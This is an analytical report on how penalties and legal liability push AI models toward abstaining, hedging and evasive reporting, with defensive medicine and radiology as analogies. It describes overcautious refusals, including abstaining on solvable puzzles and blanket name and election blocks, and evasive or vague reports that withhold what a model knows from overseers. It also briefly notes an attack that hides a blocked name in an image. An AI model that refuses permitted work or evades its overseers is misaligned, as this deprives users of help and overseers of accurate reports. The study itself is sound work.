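An overseer would also learn little from the reasons a model gives for abstaining. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions on the logic puzzles. The stated reason was time or effort in 59% of them (for example, "This is taking too long") and the puzzle's difficulty in 23%. Only 14% described an actual contradiction in the reasoning. The reasons were much the same for puzzles the model would have got wrong as for puzzles a less penalised version usually solved. In one case, the model trained at λ = 10 followed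 the reasoning of a correct solution almost to the end, then abstained, giving as its reason that the problem was getting complicated.

### Caution that spreads

Ideally, a model would be cautious only when told that errors would be heavily penalised. Both groups that tried to train such a model had poor results. Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty from question to question during training and stated it in each prompt. The resulting model's abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points across the whole range, compared with 34 points for models trained separately at each penalty. It behaved much like a model trained at the average penalty of 3.6.

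Wu and colleagues, at ByteDance, trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with the instruction that Kalai and colleagues had proposed, choosing a new threshold at random for each problem. The model mostly ignored the threshold. It refused too often even when the prompt said that mistakes carried no penalty, so it solved fewer problems than a model with ordinary training. If these findings carry over to larger systems, a developer couldn't easily train one model to be more cautious with a regulator than with other users. The developer would have to maintain separate models or make one model as cautious with everyone as the strictest regulator demands.

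Wu and colleagues had more success when they trained the model to answer every question and state how likely its answer was to be right, rewarding it for accurate probabilities. On a hundred very hard competition problems, this model got 39.5% right, slightly more than the 36.1% of an ordinarily trained one, and its calibration error (0 is perfect) fell from 0.56 to 0.18. Calibration also improved somewhat on factual questions, which were not part of the training, but the error was still poor at 0.46, down from 0.82 for the original model.

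Having a model state probabilities doesn't reduce the number of correct answers lost to a harsh threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a similar confidence-reporting model on MATH and discarded every answer with a stated confidence below the level that λ = 10 requires. Only 42.7% of the responses were then correct answers, and the model lost about five correct answers for each error it avoided, more than with Reinforced Hesitation. However, an overseer who receives all the answers with their probabilities can choose which to ignore, which isn't possible when a model has learned to say "I don't know" instead of answering.

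Asking a model for a probability may even discourage it from abstaining indiscriminately. When Zong and colleagues removed that request from their prompt but kept the stated scoring and some advice about truthfulness, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 56% to 25%. The extra abstentions were also less concentrated on questions it would have got wrong.

Training on stock phrases can make models overcautious in a different way. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) studied why models trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuse harmless ones that sound similar, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?". They split each of 256 example refusals into a formulaic opening ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and an explanation of what was wrong with the request. They trained copies of the same models on the openings, the explanations or both.

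Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of a set of harmless but alarming-sounding questions after training on formulaic openings and explanations together, and 71% after training on explanations alone. Removing the openings made little difference to safety. Compliance with dangerous requests stayed at 2% in one test and rose from 2% to 6% in another.

Much of the damage came from repeating the same phrase, whatever its words were. When Kim and Kim replaced the refusal with "Thank you for asking!" at the start of every explanation, the model still answered only 44% of the harmless questions. When they used fifteen different wordings of the refusal, it answered 55%. In another test, they added the repeated phrase only to training examples that contained a particular word. When that word was "money", the model answered 36% of harmless questions about money, down from 60%.

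These were refusals of dangerous requests, so they are only analogous to the effects of penalties for falsehood. But a developer who wants to limit its exposure would very likely use stock wording. If it trained an agent to begin with "I cannot speculate about the cause of incidents", the agent might learn to refuse whenever it saw the word "incident", including when an overseer asked how many incidents there had been that week.

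### Scores that reward evasion

A developer who measures only falsehoods will not see evasive answers as damage. For example, Ren and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, MASK, tests honesty separately from accuracy. Evaluators first ask a model neutral questions to establish what it believes, then put it in a situation that pressures it to say something else, such as writing on behalf of a company with something to hide. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model said before. The headline honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so an evasive answer counts for as much as a truthful one.

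That is a reasonable way to measure lying, since someone who declines to answer hasn't lied, but it is a poor target for training. Suppose a model tells the truth in 50 cases out of 100, evades in 20 and lies in 30, for a score of 70%. The developer could raise the score to 100% by training the model to tell the truth in the 30 cases where it lied, or by training it to evade in all 100 cases, though an overseer would then learn nothing from its answers.

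Accuracy on answered questions can also rank a nearly silent model best. Of the methods that Zong and colleagues tried on Llama-3-8B, the instruction that reduced its coverage to 0.2% produced the lowest share of false answers, 12%, though the model gave so few answers that this figure is very uncertain. Under the same instruction, the model withheld nearly all of its errors, which was also the best result on that measure.

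Their own measure avoids this. It is the share of would-be errors that a model withholds minus the share of would-be correct answers that it withholds. A model that abstains on everything or at random scores 0, and one that withholds all its errors and nothing else scores 1. The nearly silent Llama scored 0.006. The same model scored 0.49 with the full prompt, which combined a request for confidence, a reward for abstaining and the advice about truthfulness. To calculate the measure, an evaluator must force a guess after each abstention and compare it with a known correct answer. This is possible in a test, but an overseer investigating a real incident usually doesn't know the correct answer.

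### Vagueness in open-ended reports

The training experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues used small models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), far fewer than leading systems have. A more capable model would be confident in more of its answers, so a given penalty would make it withhold fewer of them. Evidence on severe penalties is also limited. Of the two most similar training studies that Mohamadi and colleagues discuss, one used the equivalent of λ = 1 and the other went no higher than 1.86, so the evidence for steep losses at λ = 10 and collapse at λ = 20 comes largely from their own experiments.

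A bigger difference from real reports is that every question had one short answer that a program or an answer key could check, which left the models almost no room to be vague. In the logic puzzles, an answer that left out some of the characters counted as a formatting error, and the penalty was one and a half times that for a wrong answer. A model that had worked out four of seven characters therefore did worse by reporting only those four than by guessing the rest. Abstaining was the only safe option, so the models learned to abstain.

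An agent that writes an incident report can also choose how specific to be. Kalai and colleagues contrast a bluff such as "September 30" with the vaguer "Sometime in autumn". The vaguer answer is right for a model that knows only the season, but a model that knows the exact date could also give it to lower its risk of a penalty. A test that accepts only the date would mark both models wrong, and one that accepts any true statement would mark both right, so neither would show that the second model had withheld what it knew.

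A second experiment by Wu and colleagues was the closest of these to a report-writing task. Their model split each solution into steps and stated its confidence in each one, and a larger model judged whether each step was correct. The calibration error for individual steps fell from 0.46 to 0.26. But the model still had to finish with a number that a program could check, and its reward depended on that number. A sentence like "Some records became unavailable during overnight processing" has no such answer to check. A developer who trained a system on such reports would probably see less outright abstention than in these experiments and more sentences that no grader could mark wrong.

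## How have AI developers responded so far to liability for false outputs?

Nobody has yet enforced a strict rule against an AI developer, but people have sued developers, or threatened to, under ordinary defamation law. The best-documented response to a real legal threat was much cruder than training models to abstain, as researchers did in the experiments described above.

In April 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had named him among the people found guilty in a bribery case. Fortune (2023) reported that, according to his lawyers, he had alerted the authorities to the bribes and was never charged. Hood gave OpenAI 28 days, and the company agreed to filter out the false statements. According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, a reader of a technology blog noticed about a month after the threat that ChatGPT broke down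 at the name "Brian Hood".

### The names ChatGPT would not produce

Few people paid attention to the blocked names until late November 2024, when users found that "David Mayer" also made ChatGPT start an answer, delete it and show an error message. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a hard-coded filter outside the model. Developers could use the names freely with the same models through OpenAI's API.

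The six names that users found have quite different histories:

| Name | What came before the block | Evidence that liability caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | ChatGPT invented a bribery conviction, and he threatened to sue | Strong, since OpenAI agreed to filter the claims |
| Jonathan Turley, US law professor | ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim, and he wrote about it but did not sue | Moderate |
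| Guido Scorza, Italian lawyer | He regularly tests data-protection rules on himself | Moderate, but under privacy law |
| Jonathan Zittrain, Harvard law professor | He says he never asked OpenAI to exclude him | Weak |
| David Faber, US news anchor | Press reports mention no complaint from him | Weak |
| David Mayer, a name many people share | OpenAI says one of its tools flagged the name by mistake | None |

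In *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024), Turley suggests that ChatGPT had told false stories about everyone on the list, and that OpenAI removed the people from its answers instead of correcting the errors. He says the company never contacted him. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024), gave a different explanation, that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. Zittrain told reporters that he didn't know why his name was on the list, according to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald as *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?*

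Legal complaints also didn't always lead to a block. Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been suing OpenAI for defamation since 2023, but Ars Technica found that ChatGPT still answered questions about him. Only Hood's case therefore firmly links a legal threat to a block, but OpenAI had promised to remove false statements about him, not every mention of his name.

OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" within days of the publicity. ChatGPT still stopped responding when the other names came up in early December 2024, and MRC Free Speech America (2025), an advocacy group, could not get it to answer a question about Turley in April 2025.

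A developer might choose such a crude fix because the penalty ratio, λ, is very large for that one name. The developer of a chatbot that answers questions about millions of subjects gains almost nothing from true statements about one mayor, but one more false statement about him could bring an expensive lawsuit. Silence is the easiest way to comply, but it also removes every true statement about him, including that he exposed the bribery.

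The filter could stop unrelated work too. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. Riley Goodside, an engineer at the data company Scale AI, showed that an attacker could end a session by hiding the name in faint text in an image. An agent with such a filter might be unable to finish an incident report because an engineer named in the log shared a blocked name, and an attacker who knew the name could put it there deliberately.

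Law professor Eugene Volokh predicted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* that companies facing negligence suits would limit output that mentioned real people, for fear that juries would find even the best designs unreasonable. Because a model can't reliably distinguish public officials from private people, he thought its answers about officials might become softer too. Negligence liability is milder than a strict rule, and Volokh considered it at least arguably justified, since other businesses pay for the harm they do.

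### Gemini and elections

In December 2023, Google announced that it would limit the election questions its chatbot, then called Bard and now Gemini, would answer, though no known lawsuit had prompted the change. By March 2024 it was applying the limits in the United States and India. Users who asked about candidates got a message suggesting that they try Google Search.

Google described this policy as caution about an important topic. Google was also under political pressure, especially in India, where a minister had accused Gemini of breaking the country's internet rules with an answer about the prime minister, Narendra Modi. But that dispute began in February 2024, two months after Google announced the policy, so it could at most have affected how quickly or broadly Google applied it. The episode is better evidence that Google responded to political risk than to legal liability.

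The restrictions also outlasted the 2024 elections. TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that Gemini still declined many questions about elections and political figures, while rivals such as OpenAI were making their chatbots more willing to discuss politics. Some of the refused questions had answers that anyone could look up, so Google's caution extended beyond claims that were likely to be false.

### What the disclaimers did in *Walters v. OpenAI*

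The Walters case began when Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely stated that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. The Georgia court refused to dismiss Walters's claim in January 2024, but in May 2025 it granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ended the case without a trial.

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives prominence to ChatGPT's disclaimers and to Riehl's admission that he didn't believe the output. The order itself relied on three independent grounds, which Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes at length:

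- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen repeated warnings, but he also knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things and that its information ended before the lawsuit was filed. He established that the claim was false within about 90 minutes.
- Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, while OpenAI's expert testified, unchallenged, about its efforts to reduce errors and warn users.
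- Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, and he could not recover any other kind.

The disclaimers therefore helped OpenAI on the first two grounds, but Walters would have lost on damages even without them. They also existed before he sued, so they were not a response to his case. The ruling matters more for what it encourages developers to do next. The think tank AEI (2025) welcomed it as an incentive to warn users repeatedly and to invest in research and training.

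Warnings are much cheaper than research, though, and a standing notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes is the same whether the model's confidence is 55% or 99%. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI also made a much broader argument, suggesting that ChatGPT's outputs can never really be factual assertions because they are "probabilistic". An overseer could hardly rely on an agent whose developer took that position about its reports. The court did not need to adopt this broader argument, because its reasoning depended on what this particular reader knew.

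Judge Tracie Cason also rejected strict liability. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make things up. Cason reasoned that, under this view, a developer could not operate a language model without facing liability for its mistakes, "no matter the care it took".

Under a strict rule, developers could not defend themselves by showing that they had taken care, but the effect of disclaimers would depend on what the rule prohibited. ChatGPT's false claim about Walters would breach a rule against false statements despite the warnings, but it might not breach a rule against distorting beliefs, because Riehl never believed it. A rule against distorting beliefs would therefore give developers a reason to make readers distrust everything a system reports.

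Later suits have not established how much a disclaimer protects an AI developer. Two defence lawyers wrote in *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) that most such cases had been dismissed or settled, often before any substantive ruling, and advised companies that disclaimers alone are insufficient. Goldman points out that if disclaimers were sufficient by themselves, there would be little left to litigate. A year after the judgment, Tedone (2026) considered it an open question whether, as people came to trust AI more, courts would keep giving disclaimers the same weight.

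### Did medical disclaimers disappear?

Fear of liability does not always produce more hedging. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) reports that the share of medical answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025.

Those years are when developers released the models. The researchers queried all of them between February and April 2025, asking each model 500 medical questions three times. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice, so "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count.

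The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. Without the mental-health questions, its average would be about 13%. The reported trend, a fall of 8.1 percentage points a year, comes from a line fitted to four yearly averages, and one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, accounts for most of the 2024 average. The 2025 figure averages four models, none of which included disclaimers in more than 2.1% of its answers.

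The parallel result for medical images is less reliable. Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But in their own results, Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, still included disclaimers in 27% of its answers about mammograms, 69% of those about chest X-rays and 26% of those about skin images. The average across all four models is about 10%, so the share probably fell by closer to half than to 95%.

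Other studies found far more disclaimers. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o added a disclaimer to 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues had found disclaimers in only 1–2% of the answers that OpenAI's late-2024 models, including a version of GPT-4o, gave about chest X-rays. The disclaimer rate evidently depends heavily on how the question is worded and what counts as a disclaimer.

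In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models and had one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, check every answer for two kinds of caution. It found advice to see a professional in 85% of the answers and a statement that the model was not qualified in only 11%. The first figure is approximate, since human coders checking a sample found such advice in 74% of the answers, while the classifier found it in 85% of the same sample. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol referred patients and caregivers to a professional practically every time but almost never said it was not qualified. This pattern did not hold across the industry, since Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus included a not-a-doctor disclaimer in 91% of its answers.

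Developers have not abandoned medical caution, although one standard phrase has become rare in many models. A referral can be more useful than that phrase because it gives the patient something to do. Reis and colleagues found that referrals became more urgent as the symptoms did, which suggests that the referrals carry some information. But three of the four models told most patients with minor complaints to see a professional, even when the human raters thought online advice was enough to start with.

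The evidence does not show why the disclaimers declined, because Sharma and colleagues could not see what developers had changed. On images, they found that models that diagnosed more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), so some of the decline may reflect greater competence. They also suggest that models may prioritise fluent conversation and user engagement. At most, the study shows that explicit disclaimers became rarer despite the threat of liability.

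### What developers say they want

Developers' published standards discourage needless hedging. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in May 2024. That version ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The February 2025 version added a rule of thumb that the assistant should mention uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic describes needless caveats as a failure of over-caution. Anthropic also asks Claude to avoid deliberate vagueness, but lets it openly decline to answer.

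In OpenAI's ranking, hedging makes a right answer rank lower and a wrong answer rank higher. Suppose a confident right answer scores 1, a hedged right answer 0.5, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −4. A system then does best to give no answer when it is less than 67% sure, hedge between 67% and 86%, and answer confidently above that. A reader who knew the scores could tell from a hedge roughly how sure the system was.

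Suppose a strict rule penalises confident falsehoods but not hedged ones, so that a hedged wrong answer scores 0 instead of −1. Hedging then becomes the best choice at any confidence up to 89%. The same qualifier could accompany a wild guess or a well-supported conclusion, and the reader could not tell them apart.

These documents state aims, which a developer can revise when its legal position changes. But they show that the largest developers currently see a commercial or ethical reason to limit hedging. Any penalty for false statements would have to outweigh that reason before it led them to hedge more.

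### Customers can leave, but overseers usually cannot

Competition gives developers a steady incentive to make their products direct. Someone who finds one chatbot evasive can open another in seconds, so each needless caveat risks losing a customer. This incentive has limits, as Google's long restriction on election questions shows.

A company that buys AI agents and reads their reports can apply similar pressure, although changing supplier may be slow and expensive. A regulator or outside evaluator has to assess the system it is given, even if the system's reports are evasive. Its complaints don't reduce the developer's sales unless it can delay a release or publish its findings. The developer's own staff can ask for a more forthcoming system, but under a strict rule their company would be fined for that system's mistakes.

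Overseers may also take longer to notice omissions. ChatGPT had millions of users, yet it had been stopping at Turley's name for more than a year before the discovery about "David Mayer" brought the blocks wide publicity. A small team reading an agent's reports would probably find it harder to spot a subject that the agent never raised.

If a system were equally direct with everyone, overseers would still benefit from customers' pressure. The experiments in which models failed to adjust their caution to a stated penalty give some reason to hope for this. But OpenAI's name filter applied to ChatGPT and not to its programming interface, so a developer can restrict one channel without retraining the model. Models also adapt to the person asking. Flathers and colleagues described the same cases in the words of a clinician, a caregiver or a patient, and asked an open question about what to do.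 For binge-eating disorder, the models recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug the US regulator has approved for it, in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, the figure rose to 79%.

There are good reasons to discuss a prescription drug differently with a patient than with a clinician, and the clinician's version also named the diagnosis. But the models clearly had the information and often left it out until the patient asked the right question. An overseer investigating a new kind of failure may not know what to ask.

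## What does defensive medicine show about reports written under threat of suit?

Lawsuits against AI developers are still too few to show how a whole industry adapts to liability. Doctors have faced the threat of lawsuits for much longer, and many practise defensive medicine, which means giving or withholding care mainly to avoid legal trouble. Katz (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, describes two forms. In assurance, doctors provide extra services, such as tests, consultations or hospital stays. In avoidance, they decline difficult procedures or patients who seem likely to sue.

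Both forms have counterparts in an AI system's reports. The survey *Comparison of accusations against physicians and the practice of defensive medicine* asked 210 doctors what they did to protect themselves legally. The shares below combine the survey's surgical and non-surgical groups.

| Defensive habit | Doctors who reported it | Closest equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining procedures in more detail | 89% | Adding caveats to a report |
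| Keeping more detailed records | 71% | Attaching longer logs |
| Avoiding treatments with high complication rates | 57% | Abstaining on difficult questions |
| Ordering extra tests | 44% | Running more checks before reporting |

Explanations and records were more common than extra tests and are less likely to uncover anything new. Katz describes a doctor who had missed a spinal abscess in a patient with back pain and an infected leg. The patient was paralysed and later died, and the doctor was sued. Six years later, the doctor ordered an MRI scan for a similar patient, almost entirely out of fear of another lawsuit. The scan found an abscess, and the patient recovered well after surgery. Unlike a standing caveat, an extra check by an AI agent could also find a problem that would otherwise be missed.

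Avoidance can begin before there is anything to report. Katz gives the example of an emergency doctor who would rather not ask about elder abuse while an assertive relative is in the room. An AI agent could similarly leave a log unopened and then truthfully say that it had found no problem.

A simple model helps to explain why defensive words are so common. In *The Ecology of Defensive Medicine and Malpractice Litigation* (Antoci, Fiori Maccioni and Russu, 2016), a defensive act is worthwhile for a doctor if its extra cost, c, satisfies

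c < p · l · Δq · S

Here p is the chance that treatment goes wrong, l is the share of injured patients who sue, Δq is how much the act reduces the doctor's chance of losing, and S is the difference in money between losing and winning. Suppose that 1% of treatments go wrong, a tenth of those patients sue, the act makes losing 10 percentage points less likely, and $400,000 is at stake. The act is worthwhile if it costs the doctor less than $40. A sentence in the notes costs the doctor far less than that, and so does a scan that an insurer pays for. An AI developer has more reason to add a caveat than an extra check, because the caveat costs almost nothing and the check uses computing time that the developer has to pay for.

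### Surveys and their limits

Most doctors say they practise defensive medicine. For *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, Nahed, Babu and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,028 American neurosurgeons and found that 72% ordered imaging solely to reduce the risk of a lawsuit and 45% had given up high-risk procedures because of liability. More than two-thirds agreed that they saw every patient as a potential lawsuit. But only 31% of the surgeons contacted completed the survey, and Nahed and colleagues acknowledge that those most worried about liability may have been more likely to reply.

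In surveys, doctors also have to name a single motive for decisions that usually have several. A surgeon may order a scan to reassure a patient, to protect her reputation and to prepare for a possible lawsuit. According to Katz, 57% of studies of defensive medicine rely on surveys of doctors, and only 9% on original statistical analysis.

Doctors also tend to overestimate their legal risk, according to Katz. In the five US states with the highest malpractice risk, 68% of doctors said they practised defensive medicine, compared with 64% in the five states with the lowest. If these answers are accurate, even a large difference in legal risk has little effect on whether doctors practise defensive medicine, though it may affect how often they do.

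Anxiety may affect assurance more than avoidance. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices* (Yılmaz Başer, Başer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 128 emergency specialists in Türkiye. More anxious doctors reported more assurance (correlation 0.38), but the correlation between anxiety and avoidance was only 0.14, which could be due to chance. Emergency doctors may simply have little freedom to turn patients away. An AI system can nearly always abstain, so its developer has more room for avoidance.

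### What happens when patients cannot sue

To test whether liability changes what doctors do, researchers need to compare similar patients under different legal rules. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, Kessler and McClellan (1996) used the changes that many US states made to their malpractice laws in the late 1980s. They analysed data on all elderly patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, who were treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 or 1990. According to a later Hoover Institution account, these patients were in hospital with a new heart attack or newly diagnosed ischaemic heart disease, in which too little blood reaches the heart.

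Kessler and McClellan compared states that had changed their liability laws with states that had not, to separate the effect of the reforms from the general rise in medical costs. Reforms that directly reduced the pressure on doctors, such as caps on damages, lowered spending by 5% to 9% with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Kessler and McClellan also found, in *How Liability Law Affects Medical Productivity* (2002), that liability affected diagnosis more than treatment.

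Later studies that used the same method on the same kind of patient did not confirm the spending result, according to Katz. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited* explains that a doctor who worries less about lawsuits after reforms may order fewer tests, which reduces spending, but may also accept riskier patients or perform more risky procedures, which increases it. Total spending can therefore hide changes in both assurance and avoidance. The total length of an AI system's reports could mislead in the same way if the system wrote more about safe subjects and nothing about risky ones.

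Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied a setting where some patients could not sue. Active-duty US military personnel cannot sue over negligent treatment at military hospitals, but they can sue over the same treatment at civilian hospitals. Their families and retired personnel can sue over treatment at either.

Frakes and Gruber first compared the care that active-duty patients received in military and civilian hospitals. Military hospitals might spend less for reasons unrelated to liability, so the researchers also measured the difference between the hospitals for patients who could sue in either. Any additional difference for active-duty patients would be due to immunity from lawsuits. Their second test used closures of military hospitals, which sent many active-duty patients to hospitals where they could sue.

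Using both methods, Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity reduced spending on hospital inpatients by about 5%, a result they described as "suggestive". Diagnostic testing fell by 22%, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The tests, listed in the researchers' appendix, were mostly imaging and endoscopy. They found no evidence in deaths or readmissions that immunity harmed patients, but did not consider this conclusive.

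These are the best available estimates of how liability changes what doctors do, and they show a moderate effect. Doctors still treated patients who could sue. Their main response to liability was to order more tests, which did not measurably improve patients' health. But military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be salaried, and active-duty patients are unusually healthy, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

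Estimates of the total cost are also fairly low. Katz estimates that defensive medicine accounts for about 2.8% of US health spending, while Antoci and colleagues cite a range of 2% to 10% for the whole liability system, including defensive medicine. These figures are consistent with the surveys, since a doctor can practise defensively occasionally without doing so in most decisions. On hospital medical wards, Katz reports, 2.9% of costs were purely defensive and another 10.1% were partly defensive.

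However, spending is a poor measure of the harm defensive wording does. Writing "a tumour cannot be excluded" is free, but it may lead the next doctor to order an expensive scan or to start ignoring such warnings. None of the spending studies covered the wording of reports.

### Hedging in radiology

Radiologists are a closer comparison because their main product is a report. A radiologist interprets a scan and writes down the findings, and the referring doctor, who may never meet the radiologist, decides what to do. Referring doctors depend on these reports much as overseers depend on an AI agent's reports.

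Radiologists distinguish hedging from honest uncertainty. McCoubrie's *The rules of actionable reporting* (2026) quotes a definition of hedging as "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment". If a radiologist writes "likely pneumonia" and is right about 80% of the time, the phrase gives the referring clinician a usable estimate. But "Pneumonia cannot be excluded" would be true of many chest X-rays, including those of healthy people.

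Radiologists can hedge even when reporting a normal scan. Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, lists substitutes for the word "normal", such as "grossly normal" and "unremarkable". He also points out that "no fracture identified" could suggest that there is a fracture and the radiologist did not look very hard for it. Brady acknowledges that uncertainty is sometimes unavoidable, but quotes a colleague's advice to "get off the fence or explain why you are on it".

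Uncertain language is common in radiology reports, but its frequency varies widely. In *Between Always and Never*, Callen, Dupont and colleagues (2020) used software to search the conclusions of 642,569 reports by 171 radiologists at one American teaching hospital, and found at least one term of uncertainty in 33.8% of them. The share for individual radiologists ranged from 20% to 55%. Some of this variation reflects the scans they read, since chest specialists used such terms in 55% of reports and general radiologists in 29.5%. But rates also varied within specialties, and the study found no significant link with years of experience.

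These figures count expressions of real uncertainty together with defensive hedging. The software's list of terms included "likely" and "probably" as well as "cannot" and "no definite". In the database incident, the software would have flagged the useful report that the clean-up script "probably deleted" the records. Two radiologists who checked samples of the reports agreed fairly well with the software and with each other, but the researchers had asked them to look for uncertainty or hedging without separating the two.

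A regulator could use similar software to count cautious words in AI reports. To tell whether the caution was honest, the regulator would also need to know how often each kind of statement proved true. A radiologist who uses uncertain terms in 55% of reports may be evasive, or may read unusually difficult scans.

The hospital study also does not show that fear of lawsuits caused the hedging. Callen and colleagues note that nobody had studied how risk aversion affects individual radiologists' reports. In *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions*, Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) list legal fears, difficult cases and a wish to soften bad news among the causes of hedging. For doctors generally, Katz reports that studies have not confirmed that being sued makes a doctor more defensive. The evidence that liability increases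 testing is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes reports vaguer.

### How referring doctors read a hedge

Hedged wording in a report can affect a patient's care. Zafar and colleagues cite research by Rosenkrantz in which the likelihood of follow-up imaging was 2% for the phrase "benign cyst" and 75% for "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded".

Those scans are worthwhile only if enough of the cysts are really tumours. The longer phrase is appropriate if the radiologist has serious doubts. If she is almost certain the cyst is harmless, "benign cyst" is more useful to the referrer, though it will occasionally be false. A strict rule would penalise her for those false reports but not for the unnecessary scans.

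Zafar and colleagues also cite a study of children's abdominal ultrasounds, in which CT scans and longer hospital stays more often followed uncertain reports. This study is weaker evidence about wording, because a difficult case could lead to both an uncertain report and more tests.

Hedging can also lead to too little action. McCoubrie reports that referrers fail to follow 20% to 50% of radiologists' recommendations and are more likely to follow those stated in absolute terms. The same qualifier could therefore cause one referrer to order an unnecessary scan and another to ignore a useful warning.

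Part of the problem is that the phrases have no agreed meaning. In an example from MIT News, "possible" pneumonia may lead to follow-up tests and "likely" pneumonia to immediate treatment. But radiologists and referring clinicians often disagree about how much certainty such phrases express. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) notes that radiologists also disagree among themselves, so much that experts' ratings of the phrases were unreliable. *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) says that vague language in reports on scans for blood clots in the lungs contributes to inconsistent interpretation and frustrates clinicians.

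Some stock phrases give the reader very little information. Radiologists often write "clinical correlation recommended", meaning that the referrer should consider the scan alongside the patient's symptoms. Brady cites a survey in which 28% of clinicians and 26% of radiologists considered the phrase meaningless, a hedge or an attempt to shift responsibility to clinicians. An AI report that ends with "human review recommended" could easily get the same reaction, since the overseer is already reviewing it.

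### Can training or a standard vocabulary help?

Training can make radiologists sound more certain. Zafar and colleagues examined 40 reports at a hospital in Karachi, then taught the radiologists to choose their words more carefully and examined 50 more. After a second, shorter session the following year, they examined another 50. The number of phrases expressing a degree of certainty fell from about two per report to just under one, then rose slightly. The share of those phrases that expressed high certainty rose from 28% to 40%, then to 46%.

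The study was small, and the cases and radiologists varied between rounds. More importantly, it did not measure whether the diagnoses were correct. Radiologists who replaced "possibly" with "consistent with" in every report would have appeared to improve even if their diagnoses were no more accurate. A developer could make the same mistake by training an AI system to hedge less without measuring its accuracy.

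A standard vocabulary gives each phrase a defined level of certainty. In the scale that Zafar and colleagues used, "consistent with" and "likely" express high probability, "possibly" is intermediate and "unlikely" is low. The scale also treats "may represent" as intermediate but "may be" as low, a distinction few readers would notice. McCoubrie says such vocabularies are not widely used.

Grading systems for particular kinds of scan, such as BI-RADS, which gives radiologists standard terms and categories for breast imaging, have a better record. Callen and colleagues cite research showing that diagnostic accuracy improved after radiologists began using such systems. But these systems suit a limited set of well-studied findings, and an AI agent may have to report an incident that nobody has categorised.

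Standard layouts may also help referrers take in a report. Brady describes a survey of almost 150 clinicians, who missed critical findings in 34.9% of unstructured reports and 17.3% of structured ones. But the two formats described different kinds of scan, which may explain part of the difference. An earlier study of 16 medical students found no significant difference in how well they understood the two formats.

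Researchers have also tried to assign probabilities to the phrases radiologists already use. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* describes a method in which language models compare pairs of phrases, rank them by certainty and convert the ranking into probabilities. These probabilities estimate how certain a phrase sounds, not how often radiologists are right when they use it. MIT News reports that MIT researchers studied radiologists' accuracy by comparing their language with actual outcomes, and looked for ways to improve the language's calibration.

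An AI developer could do this on a much larger scale by recording every claim an agent marks "probably" and checking how many turned out to be true. But if the developer penalized only the false "probably" claims, that could train the agent to write "possibly" every time, and every report would still use an approved term.

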